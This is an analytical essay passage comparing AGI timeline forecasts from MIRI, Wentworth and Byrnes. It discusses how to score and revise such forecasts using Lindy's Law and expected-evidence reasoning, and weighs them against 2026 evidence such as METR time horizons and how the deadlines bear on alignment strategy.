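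- AI research had become more exciting and better funded, so it would probably attract more talented people.
- AGI was getting more scholarly attention, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made it their stated goal.
- Research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability.
- AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, suggested that outperforming the best humans took fewer new ideas than MIRI had expected.

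The first three reasons concern how hard people would work on AGI, and only the fourth concerns how hard it is to build. Within a few months, AlphaGo went from being unable to beat the weakest professionals in standard play to dominating the best. MIRI was struck by how few obstacles existing techniques ran into when people scaled them up, and saw no large conceptual advance behind AlphaGo's improvement. It lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AGI would need.

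MIRI gave up on its main programme in December 2020, partly because the work was too slow. It wrote at the time that the field was "working under a deadline", but did not give a date.

MIRI finally gave numbers in January 2024, from a poll of most of its researchers the previous autumn. Their estimates had a median of 9 years, or about 2032, and a mean of 14.6 years. Most answered less than ten years, but one answer of 52 years raised the mean. If ten people took part, for example, the mean of the other nine answers was 10.4 years. MIRI's 2025 book argues for a halt to AI development, and its argument depends on AGI being possible soon but not on a particular year.

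### Wentworth and Byrnes

In *The Plan*, Wentworth estimated that artificial general intelligence was 10 to 15 years away. He called this a gut estimate, based on how much AI had surprised him over the previous decade. His own understanding of the technology suggested that another AI winter, a slump in funding and interest, was quite possible, but he gave this less weight because that understanding had been a poor guide to recent progress.

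He explained his reasoning more fully in a comment on the 2022 edition of *The Plan*. He thought AI was about one advance short of human level, and that this advance would be as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. The transformer had arrived only about five years after the previous shift, and another five years had passed, so he was nervous that the next one was imminent. But he expected it to be harder. He wouldn't say why, because a list of the obstacles might help people overcome them. He gave a 20 to 30 per cent chance of AGI in about five years, and his median estimate remained later. He said that if one or two more years went by without such an advance, he would expect it to take much longer.

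Two years later he described two scenarios, which depended on whether models like OpenAI's o1 and o3 could improve themselves without human help across many areas, which he called criticality. These were the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. If such models could reach criticality, they would probably do so within two to three years. If they couldn't, AGI still required about one more advance as big as the transformer, and ten years seemed reasonable. He leaned towards the slower scenario without much confidence.

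His slower scenario, ten years from December 2024, gives a date of 2034, which is within the range of 2031 to 2036 that he gave in 2021. The estimate had therefore hardly changed, although by his own rule it should have moved later, because two years had passed without the advance he was waiting for. He now also took a much faster scenario seriously. His 2025 post gives no new date. A commenter asked for one and suggested that the truth might lie between the two scenarios, with steady progress and about five years to go.

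Byrnes gives no year in his 2025 review. He writes only that "someone someday" will work out the brain's learning algorithm or reinvent something like it.

Both men thus expect AGI to need something new, and people often treat that as a reason to relax. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues against this with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In a common form of the rule, which reproduces the post's figures,

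P(no new advance within x years) = t ÷ (t + x)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance reaches 25 per cent after three more years and 50 per cent after nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the post dates to sixteen years ago, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years.

The rule ignores everything specific to the technology, and a new idea also takes time to mature. Wentworth noted that transformer models took two or three years to become impressive, and adding that to the three years gives five or six. His 2022 forecast is close to the rule's estimate. The transformer was then five years old, and AGI within five years would have required a new advance within about two and a half years. The rule gives that a 33 per cent chance, slightly above his 20 to 30 per cent, which is consistent with his view that the next step was harder.

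| Date | Author | Wording | Probability | Meaning of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | MIRI | Quite possibly not by 2035, but more likely before then than MIRI used to think | In words only | Not stated |
| December 2020 | MIRI | The field has "a deadline" | None | Not stated |
| Autumn 2023 | MIRI researchers | Median 9 years, mean 14.6 | None beyond the averages | The definition in a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site |
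| December 2021 | Wentworth | Median 10 to 15 years | 50% by 2031 to 2036 | Not stated |
| December 2022 | Wentworth | Perhaps 5 years, median later | 20–30% for about 5 years | Human-level AI, which then improves quickly |
| December 2024 | Wentworth | 2 to 3 years, or about 10 | The slower case is likelier | AI that can improve itself across many areas |
| December 2025 | Byrnes | "Someday" | None | A new intelligent species that could run the world by itself |

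### Why most of these cannot be scored

Nearly all the dates are still in the future. The earliest is the start of Wentworth's faster scenario, in December 2026.

Forecasts without numbers will be hard to score even after their dates have passed. Forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. MIRI's "medium-to-high" probability of no AGI by 2035 could mean 50 per cent or 80 per cent. If AGI arrives before then, the error is 0.25 on the first reading and 0.64 on the second, so the forecast would look either uninformative or badly wrong. "Moderately higher" is even harder to score, because it could describe a rise from 20 to 25 per cent or from 20 to 40.

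Some people avoid giving dates or probabilities on principle. One writer, quoted in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, thought that naming particular years harmed clear thinking and feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". The commenter replied that nobody can judge a person's accuracy without statements of the form "I expect X by Y". Both have a point. A made-up number can mislead its own author, but MIRI cited its timelines as a reason for changing its strategy, so its donors needed at least a rough range to judge the change.

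MIRI now wants governments to halt AI development, which would probably delay AGI past the dates its researchers predicted. Their forecasts would then be wrong because MIRI got the policy it wanted. The researchers could avoid this problem by predicting when AGI would arrive without a halt, but readers could then check those forecasts only if no halt occurred.

### Repeated revisions in one direction

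Readers can already check how a forecaster's estimates move. If someone can predict that next year's evidence will raise their probability, they should raise it now. The average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, should therefore equal today's estimate:

expected future probability = present probability

Suppose a forecaster gives 40 per cent to AGI by 2035, and next year's evidence will move her either up to 60 or down to 30. If q is the chance of moving up, then

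60q + 30(1 − q) = 40, so q = 1/3

She will lower her estimate twice as often as she raises it, but the increases will be twice as large, so her expected revision is zero even though the most likely revision is a small decrease. If she thought the two outcomes were equally likely, her average future estimate would be 45, and her estimate today should also be 45.

A forecaster who keeps revising a predicted date in the same direction has probably reacted too little to the evidence each time. But short runs often happen by chance. If revisions in either direction are equally likely, two in a row will match half the time, three a quarter of the time and six only about 3 per cent of the time.

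MIRI moved towards earlier dates in 2017 and again by 2023, but two changes are too few to show whether it was reacting too little to new evidence. The surprise of some of its staff at later models is a better reason to suspect that it was. In 2017 MIRI had already noticed that existing techniques improved a great deal with scale. In its January 2024 update it wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came largely from scaling up existing techniques, had impressed some of its staff more than they had expected.

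The same reasoning limits how often large revisions should occur. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. A forecaster whose estimates of 15 per cent are accurate should later raise them to 30 at most half the time. If 60 per cent of them rose to 30, and the event then happened in 30 per cent of those cases, it would happen at least 18 per cent of the time overall, and the original 15 would have been too low. A single doubling is therefore unremarkable, but doubling most estimates of this kind would suggest that the original ones were too low.

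The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to median dates. Under Lindy's Law, each year without an advance moves the median date two years later, because one year has passed and the expected wait has grown by another. A forecaster can move the median later every year without making a mistake, as long as a rare breakthrough would move it much earlier.

Forecasters can also overreact to recent news. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) described how forecast timelines shortened sharply after o1 and o3, then lengthened in the second half of 2025 to beyond where they had been before those models. An update to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reported that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. If Wiblin is right that AI simply became a bit more useful every month throughout,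 many forecasters gave too much weight to the latest news.

In 2020, a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on AI timelines, gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that her own probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot" around those figures.

### The evidence in late 2026

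METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. METR later corrected an error that had inflated the figures for recent models by up to a quarter. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure beyond that with its current tasks.

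If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling about every four months, as more recent estimates suggest, it will reach a month of full-time work around the middle of 2027. An AI that could complete such tasks would still not be AGI, because tasks that testers can mark automatically are easier to train on than most work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses rapidly growing revenue and a breakthrough in mathematics, but also AI's continued poor performance at running a business, and gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

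The Redwood Research post predicts that by the end of 2026, AIs will succeed half the time at software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs little original thinking. METR's tasks give reliable measurements only up to 16 hours, so testing this prediction will require a new method.

In December 2024, Wentworth thought another AI winter was likely within about a year if the excitement about reasoning models was overblown. No winter came, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77 per cent more than in 2025.

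This should lower the odds of his slower scenario. Suppose he gave it 60 per cent, with a 70 per cent chance of a winter in that scenario and a 5 per cent chance in the faster one. (He published none of these numbers.) After no winter,

P(slower) = (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

The calculation exaggerates the change because it allows only two possibilities. The commenter's intermediate case, in which progress continues for about five more years, also predicts no AI winter.

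Forecast dates also depend on what people count as AGI. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

Current AI systems don't come close to meeting Byrnes's definition, since none can run the world by itself. Wentworth's definition is harder to apply because it depends on how far AI can improve itself without human help. 80,000 Hours lists AI starting to build itself among the developments of 2026, but qualifies this with "maybe".

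### Years needed and years left

In 2021, Wentworth privately thought his plan would take about 8 years and expected AGI in 10 to 15 years, leaving a margin of 2 to 7 years. The 2022 edition of *The Plan* gave 7 years for the plan and 9 to 14 years until AGI, so the margin was the same.

Comparing only typical values leaves out part of the risk. If there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance of AGI in about five years, a plan that needed seven years had at least that chance of finishing too late. Even if nothing went wrong with the research, the plan had at most a 70 to 80 per cent chance of success. This is compatible with the "better than 50/50" he had claimed the year before, but it leaves less room for error than a margin of 2 to 7 years suggests.

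As of 2024, a plan due to finish at the end of 2029 would be completed in time if artificial general intelligence were ten years away, but not if it were two or three years away. On the shorter timeline, Wentworth thought a good outcome would probably require handing much of the alignment research to AI.

He had also said in 2021 that he would change strategy once AGI was 18 to 24 months away. By December 2025, AGI was only 12 to 24 months away in his faster scenario, yet he was still looking for the next piece of basic theory. He may have thought that scenario too unlikely to act on, but his rule doesn't include a threshold for how likely a short deadline has to be. As a fallback, he wrote that if AGI were two years away, he would spend a few months making his algorithms for finding abstractions more efficient, then use them to study what AI systems represent internally. But he still has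 no such algorithms that work well on a large modern network.

MIRI has responded to short timelines in several ways. In 2017 it reasoned that few important new groups would have time to appear, so it put more effort into its relationships with existing ones such as OpenAI and DeepMind. It also favoured research that could pay off sooner, and Soares handed over management duties to spend more time on research. In 2020 it stopped its main programme. By 2024 it was trying to delay artificial general intelligence by persuading governments to halt AI development, or at least to build the legal and technical means to halt it later.

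Wentworth faced a similar deadline but continued his work. The value of an unfinished project probably explains this difference from MIRI better than dates do. MIRI was looking for an alternative to the methods behind present-day AI, and an unfinished one would be of little use to a company about to build AGI. Wentworth expects even partial understanding of abstraction to help people judge other proposals, so he would lose less by running out of time. Byrnes has another reason to continue. If he is right about where AGI will come from, he can infer little about how long he has from rapid progress in language models.

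A short deadline also makes policy work harder, because international agreements take years to negotiate. Partly for this reason, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the organization's 2024 strategy. They thought persuading AI companies and researchers was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.
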